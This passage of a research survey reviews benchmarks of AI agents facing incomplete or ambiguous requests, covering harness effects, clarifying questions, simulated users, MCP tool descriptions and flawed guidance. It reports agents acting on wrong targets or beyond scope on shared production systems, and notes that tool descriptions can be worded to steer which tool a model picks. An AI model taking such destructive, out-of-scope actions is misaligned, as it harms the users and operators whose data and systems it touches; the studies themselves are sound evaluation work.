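No harness was best for every model. On the incomplete versions, moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses, but it was used in both the best of the 20 model-harness pairings, with GLM-5.3 at 30.6%, and the worst, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 4.9%.

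*Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of how models and harnesses interact, reports that Harness-Bench found weaker models depend more on their harness. Huang and colleagues' results for the full version fit this pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 82.6% and 84.7% in all four harnesses, while DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 35.4% to 81.3%. But on the incomplete versions, Sol ranged from 6.9% in NanoBot to 24.3% in OpenClaw, a difference that a test with only complete instructions would have missed.

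Small differences in these rankings deserve little weight. Codex beat OpenClaw by 1.5 points on the incomplete versions, but was ahead on only 24 of the 48 tasks and behind on 19. An agent can also lose points over the required steps even when its output has no faults. In one run of the access-log task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a report that passed every output check, but it failed on completion because it hadn't first listed the available tools and had opened a preview.

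The five-minute limit affects the rankings too. On the incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time in 17.5% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 0.3%, so speed may explain part of the difference between them. For rough comparison, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists a Terminal-Bench 2.0 entry whose median run took 6.3 minutes, although AM-Bench's adapted tasks may be shorter. Leaving out the runs that reached the limit hardly changes the effects of the gaps. Success on the full version becomes 79.2%, and missing information still does more harm than ambiguous information. However, the leading harness when the goal is ambiguous changes from OpenClaw to NullClaw.

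### Acting on the wrong target

AM-Bench's completion score is zero both for an agent that stops and for one that does the wrong job, but on a live server the wrong job can delete a company's database. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced UnderSpecBench to distinguish the two outcomes. It has 69 families of server-operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository, restarting a service or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

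Within a family, only the wording of the request changes, along three axes:

- Intent clarity has four levels and concerns how explicitly the request states the action.
- Target certainty, also with four levels, runs from a full, unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius has two levels: a contained system, or a shared production system where a mistake spreads and nobody can undo it.

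The combinations give 32 wordings per family and 2,208 prompts in total. The correct action is the same for all 32.

A script compares the system's state before and after each run. A safe success means the agent performed the intended action on the intended object and did nothing else. A wrong-target outcome means it acted on another object. An action is beyond scope if it is broader or more destructive than necessary, even if it is on the right object. One run can be both wrong-target and beyond scope. The last column below is calculated from the others and covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

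| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Beyond scope | Either violation | Either violation, if the agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 56% |
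| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 68% |

The abstract of Ji and colleagues' paper reports violations in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but those percentages cover only the runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the rate is 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek V4 had both the most safe successes and the most violations because it acted in 83.0% of runs, while the other four configurations acted in about half. When it acted, its violation rate was no lower than most of the others'. An operator worried about deleted data might therefore rank it last, even though it ranks first by safe success.

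An uncertain target hurt performance most. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% with a uniquely named target to 8.6% with the vaguest one, and wrong-target actions rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering safe success from 50.9% to 29.4%. Blast radius had almost no effect on whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared production systems. These pooled figures give extra weight to DeepSeek V4, the least cautious of the five, but blast radius made little difference in any configuration.

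How often agents went beyond scope depended more on the kind of system than on the warning in the request. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks, 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, and at most 37.6% on each of the other seven types of task. A change to shared traffic rules can affect services that the user never mentioned, whereas deleting one branch affects only that branch.

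Ji and colleagues turned off all requests for human confirmation and simulated the larger services, so the rates don't predict how often a supervised agent would cause an incident. The models were also small or already dated by late 2026. Like AM-Bench, UnderSpecBench counts only one intended action as correct, even when the wording permits others. If "the old one" fits several branches, no agent can reliably choose the right one, so any agent that acts will have a low safe-success rate. Agents could still choose not to act, but the share of runs in which they acted fell only from 70.9% to 59.5% as the description of the target went from unique to vaguest.

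## When agents ask for clarification, and what it recovers

When a user tells an agent to delete "the old one" and several branches fit, the agent can ask which one she means, look for evidence in its surroundings, or assume an answer and carry on. Asking interrupts the user and delays the work until she replies, and Pu and colleagues add that too many questions erode her trust. Looking for evidence takes time and tokens, and can break a rule if the agent opens private files. Assuming an answer causes problems only if the answer is wrong.

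The sales manager's phrase "the team" matched two address lists. Suppose the agent thinks the eight-person list is 70% likely to be the right one. A one-minute search of last month's emails would raise that to 95%, while answering a question would take the manager five minutes. Whether the agent should send the email now, search first, or ask the manager depends on how much harm a wrong email would do.

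| | Expected cost if a mistake costs 1 hour | Expected cost if a mistake costs 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Assume | 0.30 × 60 = 18 minutes | 0.30 × 600 = 180 minutes |
| Look, then assume | 1 + 0.05 × 60 = 4 minutes | 1 + 0.05 × 600 = 31 minutes |
| Ask | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

An agent should ask rather than assume when $(1-p)L > c$, where $p$ is the chance that the assumption is right, $L$ is the time a mistake wastes and $c$ is the time a question takes. If a question takes about five minutes and a mistake wastes an hour, the agent should ask when it is less than about 92% sure. If a mistake wastes ten hours, the threshold rises to about 99%.

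This calculation works only if the agent knows it is making a choice. The manager's request didn't mention returned goods, so an agent that never considers them has no reason to ask.

### Noticing that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice such gaps in software work. The researchers started with the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which ask an agent to resolve issues reported in real software projects. Human reviewers had already confirmed that these reports contained enough detail. The researchers then used GPT-4o to condense each report into a summary that conveyed the general problem but left out what a programmer would need to solve it, such as error messages and code.

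Each agent received either a full report or a summary, and could question a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o. The ideal agent would ask about every summary and no full report. An agent that couldn't tell them apart would be right about half the time. The researchers tried three sets of instructions. In the mildest, they told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and in the strongest, they told it that success depended on having all the details. The table shows how often each model correctly chose whether to ask.

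| Model | Mild encouragement | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Models with similar scores could behave in opposite ways. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, while Llama, when strongly encouraged to ask, did so about nearly everything, including 93% of the full reports. Claude Sonnet 4 did best. It asked needless questions about 3% of the full reports and asked nothing about 18% of the summaries. When the instructions didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any.

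Real gaps may be harder to notice than these, because a report can look detailed and still lack a crucial fact. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that reports people had naturally left vague included code, error messages and links more often than the study's summaries did.

### What the answers restored

A separate experiment required the agents to ask questions, so it measured how much the answers helped rather than whether the agents noticed that information was missing. The agents had at most three exchanges with the simulated user, which had access to the full report, the developers' comments on it and the files that needed changing.

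When they could ask questions, all six models solved significantly more issues than from the summaries alone, but significantly fewer than with the full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their full-report scores, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. These percentages include issues the models could solve from the summaries alone, so questions recovered a smaller share of the lost performance. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 74%" is also relative, so a rise from 20% to 35% of issues solved would count as 75%.

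Models that were better at programming didn't always make better use of the answers. Judging from its figures, Sonnet 4 solved about 69% of issues when given full reports. It solved only 41.8% with questions, barely more than the older Sonnet 3.5 (39.6%).

The models also asked in different ways. The two Sonnet models usually read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek asked straight away, often about implementation details that the person reporting the issue wouldn't know. Llama asked few questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and they were too general to draw out much information.

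These models date from 2025 or earlier. Researchers have since tested newer ones on other tasks, and how often they ask still varies widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for questioning the user on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the run and Sonnet's 50%, by which time an agent may already have acted on a guess. Other work tries to improve the quality of the questions, such as *Asking What Matters* (2026), which uses rewards to train models to ask better ones about software tasks.

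### Estimating the value of unanswered questions

Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. Whenever a run included a question, they replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of that task:

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)\,J + C\,F$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $F$ is the success rate over the three matching runs with full information. Suppose an agent fails an incomplete task three times, asking a question in only one of those runs, and succeeds in two of its three runs on the full version. The run with the question now scores 2/3 and the other two stay at 0, so the agent's estimated success rate rises from 0% to 22%.

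| Version | Runs with a question | Observed success | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Questions help most when the goal is missing. Agents asked a question in 31.8% of those runs. Of the runs with a question, 95.2% had failed, and the matching runs with full information succeeded 80.3% of the time. Multiplying these three rates gives a gain of about 24 percentage points, nearly all of it from work the agents had left unfinished.

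Clarification leaves most constraint violations in place. Estimated compliance rises only from 46.6% to 50.8% when a constraint is ambiguous, and from 4.7% to 9.4% when it is missing. When a constraint was missing, the few agents that asked a question would have succeeded 64.8% of the time with full information, so answers would have been useful. But agents asked in only 4.2% of the missing-constraint failures that full information could have prevented, compared with 37.0% when the goal was missing.

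One reason is that an agent doesn't ask about a rule it doesn't know exists. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents asked almost as rarely when the request did mention a restriction but left its scope unclear. Perhaps the difference is that an agent can't continue without a goal, but it can open the file and finish the report without ever needing to resolve an unclear permission.

The estimate is generous in assuming that the user supplies everything that was missing and that the agent then performs as if it had known all along. It also ignores any violation the agent committed before asking. However, it doesn't account for the possibility that agents might ask more often if they expected a reply.

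The harness had a large effect on how often agents asked for clarification. On the incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its NullClaw runs but only 3.0% of its OpenClaw runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4%) than in NullClaw (10.5%). Codex had a higher observed success rate than NullClaw, but NullClaw's estimated rate is 6.4 points higher. A company whose staff can answer questions and a company that runs its agents overnight might therefore prefer different harnesses.

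### A tool for asking the user

Pu and colleagues did answer the agents' questions, using a language model that had access to the complete request. Their collection, LHAW, contains 285 tasks with information removed, drawn from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair. They gave agents a tool called `ask_user` and told them that the task might be missing critical information. The table shows pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) for two of the five models.

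| Benchmark | Model | Runs with a question | pass@3 without the tool | pass@3 with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39.0% | 71.0% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 87% | 33.8% | 40.3% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69.0% | 91.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79.0% | 79.0% |

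Despite large gains on MCP-Atlas, the models still scored lower than on the complete tasks, where GPT-5.2 scored 100% and Sonnet 87%. On the software tasks, the models differed mainly in whether they asked for clarification. On the 31 software tasks where the missing information was critical, the clarification tool raised GPT-5.2's pass@3 from 0% to 71%. Sonnet rarely used the tool, and its pass@3 rose only from 45% to 48%.

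How often an agent asks also seems to depend on its instructions. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of Pu and colleagues' office runs but in only 23% of the sessions in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, which drew its tasks from the same collection. The warning that information might be missing probably explains much of the difference. Users don't usually give such a warning, because they don't know they have left something out.

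To compare the value of questions, Pu and colleagues divided each gain by the number of questions asked. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet both gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions, so it gained only 0.07 points per question, compared with Sonnet's 0.17.

They also tested whether Sonnet would ask fewer questions if interrupting the user seemed more disruptive. One version of the instructions described the user as sitting with the agent and waiting to help. Another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Sonnet asked 266 questions over 300 runs in the first case and 124 in the second. The questions to the executive raised the average share of checkpoints (intermediate results that the grader looks for) that Sonnet passed by 16.7 points, or about 0.13 per question. The 142 additional questions to the waiting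 user added another 8.9 points, or about 0.06 per question. A limit on interruptions may therefore remove mostly the less useful questions.

These figures don't show when an agent should ask, because Pu and colleagues did not estimate how much the user's time is worth. An extra 0.06 points may justify questioning someone who is already waiting, but not waking an engineer at night.

### Requirements that arrive over several turns

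A correct answer to a clarifying question can still help less than the same information in the original request. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into small pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. A simulated user gave the general aim first, then revealed at most one more piece per turn. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with fifteen models.

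Scores were on average 39% lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. The rewording wasn't the main cause, because models that received all the pieces in a single message scored 95.1% as well as with the original text. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's best results for an instruction fell by only 16%, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

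The models tended to offer a complete answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then kept relying on that answer after new information contradicted it. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the problem appeared even when an instruction was spread over only two turns. Repeating all the earlier information at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 65.3%, still far below the 93.0% it scored with complete instructions.

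All 15 models are now old, so the 39% may not hold for current ones. The experiment also differs from an agent asking for clarification, because the user gave the model information whether or not it had asked. But the result casts doubt on the assumption in Huang and colleagues' estimate that an agent that gets an answer performs as well as one that knew everything from the start. Laban and colleagues advise users to collect all the requirements into one message and start a new conversation, but starting over is harder for an agent that has already changed files or sent emails.

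### Why asking is hard to score

Many benchmarks count an agent's question as a failure, because the work stays unfinished if nobody replies. AM-Bench records questions separately from completion. In 112 runs with a missing goal, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness broke no rules but didn't complete the task. It asked for clarification in 55 of them, but all 112 received the same completion score, so a developer who compares agents only by completion has no reason to prefer one that asks.

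Rewarding every question would be no better, since an agent like Llama could score well by always asking. A fair test needs fully specified tasks too, where a question wastes the user's time. It may also need to credit agents that state an assumption and go ahead. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and write a report, distinguishes these agents from those that ask and those that show no sign of noticing the missing information. A stated assumption lets the user correct a draft, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent the email.

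Benchmarks that let agents ask questions usually rely on a simulated user to answer them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real person. Pu and colleagues instructed theirs to find the exact details missing from the request. A real user, such as the sales manager, might reply "the usual one" or not reply until the next morning.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, expressed themselves too uniformly and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users than with people.

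Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Lost in Simulation*, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user also shifted success rates by up to nine percentage points, more than any model gained from asking for clarification on TheAgentCompany's tasks.

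Tests of simulated users can miss such problems. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the four sets of tests for simulated users detected the bias.

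## How descriptions of tools and resources mislead agents

An agent can fail even when the request is complete, because its only information about its tools comes from written descriptions. The sales manager had no reason to know that her agent's tool had a limit, so a clearer request from her wouldn't have recovered the 400 missing sales.

### How an agent learns what it can use

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic proposed and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have adopted. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and a client inside the harness connects to it. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, trace how an agent handles a question about Apple's third-quarter income. The client first requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name,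 description and input schema (the formal specification of its inputs), and the client adds this text to the prompt. The model then picks `get_financial_statement` and fills in the company's ticker symbol and the type of statement.

The model never sees the tool's code. MCP sets the format of the exchange but not the quality of the descriptions. *DADL* (2026), which proposes a language for describing tools, notes that MCP leaves matters such as pagination (splitting long results into pages) entirely to each server. The developer of the sales tool could follow the standard without mentioning the 1,000-record limit. Servers can also offer data sources and ready-made prompts, as *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) explains, but most research has looked at tools.

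Hasan and colleagues point out that a tool description specifies what the tool does and which inputs it accepts, but is also part of the prompt, so its wording affects when the model uses the tool. If the sales tool's developer added "use this for every question about revenue" to the description, the model would probably call the tool more often, even though the tool itself hadn't changed.

### A tool that fetches too much

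One of Hasan and colleagues' examples is a Yahoo Finance server with a tool for past share prices. According to the tool's description, the model can specify either a period or "start and end". The description doesn't define "start" and "end" as inputs or give a date format.

In their scenario, a company builds an assistant on this server, and requests for the last month's prices work well. Then users ask questions such as "What happened around last March?" The model can't tell how to enter the dates, so it falls back on the period option and fetches several years of prices. The answer may still be correct, but the model has to read the extra data, which makes the assistant slower and more expensive.

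A modified version of the server names the inputs `start_date` and `end_date` and gives the format as yyyy-mm-dd. With this version, the model requests only the dates it needs. Calling the original tool directly wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the tool worked correctly every time.

### How common the defects are

To find out how many tools have such problems, Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 MCP servers used in earlier studies. They derived six components of a good description from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, including tutorials, blog posts and research papers. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on every component. An average below 3 counted as a defect, or "smell", a programmers' term for a sign of a deeper problem.

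| Component | What a good description provides | Tools with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does | 56.0% |
| Guidelines | When and how to use it | 89.3% |
| Limitations | Where it fails or works less well | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | What each input means | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | At least three or four sentences, more for a complex tool | 79.1% |
| Examples | Samples of correct use | 77.9% |

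97.1% of the tools had at least one defect. Statistical tests did not show that tools from companies and other official organisations scored better than those from volunteers. The full description of PayPal's invoice tool, for example, was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

The 97.1% partly reflects a demanding standard. Airbnb's search tool counted as having an unclear purpose because the three models scored it 3, 2 and 3. But if examples were optional, only one more tool would pass, and even if a description needed only a clear purpose and adequate guidelines, 89.6% would still fail.

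Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, compared tool descriptions from 10,831 servers with the tools' code, so they could also find false statements. They sorted the defects into 18 types. In 3,449 cases the description gave an input the wrong meaning, and in 3,093 it didn't explain what the tool returns. The most common defect, with 7,894 cases, was a name that other tools also used, such as `read_file`. A shared name matters only when an agent has access to more than one tool with that name. GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, did the comparisons, so the counts also depend on its accuracy.

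### Effects on which tool the model chooses

Wang and colleagues also tested whether these defects affect which tool a model chooses. They wrote good and poor descriptions for ten kinds of server and gave GPT-4o mini 100 requests for each. Clearly describing what a tool does and when to use it had the largest effect, raising the rate at which the model chose the tool from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy raised the rate by 8.8 percentage points, completeness by 5.9 and conciseness by 1.5.

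A clear purpose had a larger effect for short requests such as "Read file." (14.2 points) than for detailed ones (9.5 points). A vague request therefore makes the model depend more on the tool description. Completeness had a smaller effect for short requests (3.6 points) than for detailed ones (8.3 points).

In a second experiment, the researchers assembled ten groups of five real servers that did the same job. They rewrote the descriptions of only one server in each group. GPT-4o mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The researchers didn't measure how often the model chose the same server before the rewrite, so it may already have chosen some of them more often than chance. The result also comes from a single model and doesn't show that the rewrite made the servers more useful.

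Faghih, Wang and colleagues likewise found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a tool's description can drastically increase how often models use it when alternatives are available. Developers who want more users therefore have a reason to write descriptions that attract models, whether or not the descriptions are accurate.

### Effects on whether the agent succeeds

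Hasan and colleagues tested whether better tool descriptions help agents complete tasks, using MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six areas, including finance, web search and map navigation. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the description of each tool. The researchers also ran the tools on small test requests, some of which they expected to fail, to collect real examples and limitations. For instance, they found that the share-price tool returns nothing when the start and end dates are the same.

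| Model | Success, original descriptions | Success, fuller descriptions | Steps per task, original | Steps per task, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

Fuller descriptions raised success by a median of 5.85 percentage points but also increased the number of steps by a median of 67.46%. Success fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and area (16.67%).

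The evidence for these drawbacks is weaker than the evidence for the gain. To save money, the researchers took the original-description results for the first three models from the paper that introduced MCP-Universe, and those runs may have differed in other ways. They ran only Qwen3-Next with both sets of descriptions under the same conditions. With the new descriptions, its success rate rose by a statistically significant 5.6 points and didn't fall in any area. Its average number of steps dropped by about a quarter, although the researchers also report that it took more steps on 74.2% of tasks. Qwen3-Next also received a shorter version of the new descriptions, because the full version wouldn't fit in its prompt.

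Judging from the percentages, three of the four declines amount to one task each. The fourth is larger but hard to interpret. GLM-4.5 solved 15 of the 55 web-search tasks in the published results and only 10 with the fuller descriptions, but the researchers had also switched to a different search tool for these tasks, so the descriptions may not have caused the decline.

### Why more text can hurt

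Longer descriptions take up more of the prompt, and the harness resends them with every model call. They may also encourage the agent to explore more. In one navigation task, Qwen3-Next with longer descriptions took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of the 11 checks instead of 8, but still failed the task. The typical model failed 17 tasks despite passing at least 80% of their checks, often because the agent reached the benchmark's step limit.

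Some of the added text is also unhelpful. Hasan and colleagues tested different combinations of components, always including the purpose, in five pairings of model and area. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 57.5% of the time with the full descriptions but 67.5% with only the purpose and guidelines. GPT-4.1 mini had written both the guidelines and the limitations for the share-price tool. The guidelines included the useful fact that the end date should be one day later than expected, because the tool returns the previous day's closing price. The limitations included the confusing remark "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability".

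No combination was best everywhere. For navigation, full descriptions worked best, with 31.0% success compared with 20.0% for those with only the purpose and guidelines. Removing the examples made no statistically significant difference in any of the five pairings, although tests with so few tasks could miss a moderate effect. Across all five, the best shorter version solved 61 of 192 tasks and the full version solved 57. That comparison is biased towards the shorter version because the researchers picked the best of several after seeing the results.

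Hasan and colleagues advise developers to start with the few components that matter most for their tools and add others only where they justify the extra text. The same trade-off applies to the requirements in a request.

### The same tools in a different format

The format in which an agent sees its available actions can change its score, even when the actions themselves are identical. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) compared MCP with a command-line interface, in which the agent types text commands. Both versions offered the same actions and passed them to the same program. They differed only in how the actions were presented, the format of the model's reply and the wording of the feedback. The paper tested six models on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). The table shows results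 for four of the models on ALFWorld and WebShop.

| Model | Household, command line | Household, MCP | Shopping, command line | Shopping, MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 35.1 | 59.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.1 | 59.5 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.7 | 67.2 | 84.5 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.3 | 95.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 |

Qwen3-14B scored 36.6 points lower with MCP than with the command line on household tasks, but 4.9 points higher on shopping. The household result is an outlier, as the median gap across all 18 pairings of model and environment was about four points. The command line was ahead in ten pairings and MCP in eight, so neither format is better in general. Some of the smaller gaps may be chance, since an unchanged agent's score can vary by several points between runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the strongest of the six models on household and science tasks, had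 scores that never differed by more than 3.8 points between the two formats.

Shi and colleagues also compared 2,004 pairs of runs that started from the same situation, with one run in each format. In 94.3% of the pairs, the two runs diverged, usually early and usually because the model chose a different action. Some pairs would probably have diverged by chance even if both runs had used the same format.

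The format also affected how well agents recovered from errors. After a failed attempt on a shopping task, Qwen3-4B's next attempt was valid 77% of the time with MCP and 50% with the command line.

To reduce formatting errors, Shi and colleagues split each step in two. The model first chooses an action, then writes it in the required format. If the format is wrong, the model corrects it without reconsidering the action. This method, called DART, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score in all six combinations of environment and format, by 0.8 to 9.0 points. There were only four opportunities for correction, so most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps separating the decision from the formatting.

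### Guidance that no longer fits

Agents also rely on manuals, recipes and records of how someone did a task before, which can be wrong from the start or become outdated. An agent's own saved notes can have the same problem, for instance if they recommend a tool it no longer has. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRAGE, a benchmark that tests how agents handle such guidance. In MIRAGE, the goal is always clear and achievable, but the guidance may be incomplete, vague or incorrect, or the environment may have changed since someone wrote it.

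The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in three simulated settings. A dash marks a combination that the researchers didn't test.

| Guidance | Navigation | Cooking | Dungeon game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 98% | 70% |
| Incomplete | – | 96% | 48% |
| Vague | – | 94% | 52% |
| Mismatched with the environment | 65% | 91% | 42% |
| Incorrect | 72% | – | 12% |
| None | 30% | – | 16% |

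Most flawed guidance was still better than none. The exception was incorrect guidance in the game, such as a recipe for a weapon that doesn't exist, which left the agent slightly worse off. People given the same guidance did better, succeeding 44% of the time. The cooking scores suggest that GPT-4.1 mini can work around many flaws, but other models struggled more. When conditions no longer matched the recipe, Qwen3-235B's success rate in cooking fell from 93% to 72%.

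Agents sometimes followed the guidance even when they could see that it didn't fit. In one navigation task, a guide written in summer directed the agent to turn left at green firs and red bushes. The agent reached the right place in winter, saw firs and bushes covered in snow, and walked on to look for the green and red ones. In a cooking task, the recipe called for corn from the farm, but the corn there wasn't ripe. The agent found corn in the shop and refused to buy it because the guide mentioned only the farm.

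Fu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on 450 tasks on realistic websites. On a copy of Reddit, it succeeded 86.7% of the time with correct guidance, between 35.2% and 56.2% with flawed guidance, and 11.4% with no guidance. When the researchers randomly removed half the steps from the guidance, the agent sometimes did worse than with no guidance.

Warning the agent about possible errors had mixed effects. In a cooking task where some ingredients were missing from storage, a warning and an example of how to recover raised success from 48% to 60%. But the same kind of warning lowered success with correct recipes from 65% to 58%, because the agent began to doubt accurate instructions. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at noticing when guidance is wrong.

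### Keeping the wording fixed

These effects are large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a new method. If the developers of the office agent whose score rose from 60% to 65% had also improved its tool descriptions, that change alone could explain the gain.

A fair comparison therefore gives both agents the same tool names, descriptions and input schemas. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that the reply format and error messages should match as well. Researchers also need to publish a saved copy of this text so that others can repeat the test. A link to the MCP server isn't enough, because the client fetches the descriptions at the start of a run, and the server's maintainer can change them between tests without the researchers noticing.

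Even when every model gets the same tool descriptions, their ranking may hold only for those descriptions. On household tasks with the command line, Qwen3-14B tied with Gemini 2.5 Flash and beat Qwen3-8B by 11.9 points. With MCP, Qwen3-14B trailed Gemini by 47.1 points and Qwen3-8B by 15.0. An important comparison is therefore worth repeating with a second presentation of the same tools.

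## Why suitable datasets are scarce and how they are built

Most of the experiments described so far used tasks that researchers had written or edited themselves. They had little choice, because a good test of how agents handle ordinary requests has five requirements that are hard to meet together:

- The requests resemble those that people really make.
- There is a record of what each person wanted, including what they didn't say.
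- The agent can do the task in a working environment, with the files, tools and accounts it needs.
- The grader accepts every valid answer.
- The solutions are absent from the data used to train the models.

### Why the requirements conflict

The sales manager's request is realistic, but nobody recorded what she wanted. If researchers had asked her to list all her requirements before she typed it, she might have remembered the returned goods and mentioned them, which would have changed the request she naturally made. If they had asked her afterwards, the report she had just read might have influenced her answer.

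Running her task also requires the company's sales records, its address book and an email system that can't reach real people. Copying the real data would expose private information. Inventing a company is safer, but the person inventing it may not think to include details such as two address lists with "team" in their names.

Realistic requests are also hard to grade. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, call a task ill-defined if its goals, constraints or success criteria are open to interpretation. A request for a sales summary is ill-defined because thousands of different summaries would be acceptable. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing only what a script can check, but then the requests become unnatural and the script may ignore the content. IFEval, a popular test of instruction following, mostly checks surface features such as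 length and keywords. Zhou and Shbita found that a dummy system that always answered "AAA" scored 17.55 on it, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. A language model can grade more open-ended answers, but on another benchmark the same judge's scores for identical answers varied by up to 2% between runs.

Keeping the tasks private protects them from ending up in training data, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Even published benchmarks can be hard to check. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed another eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to reach a verdict on the other four.

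### Reusing records of human work

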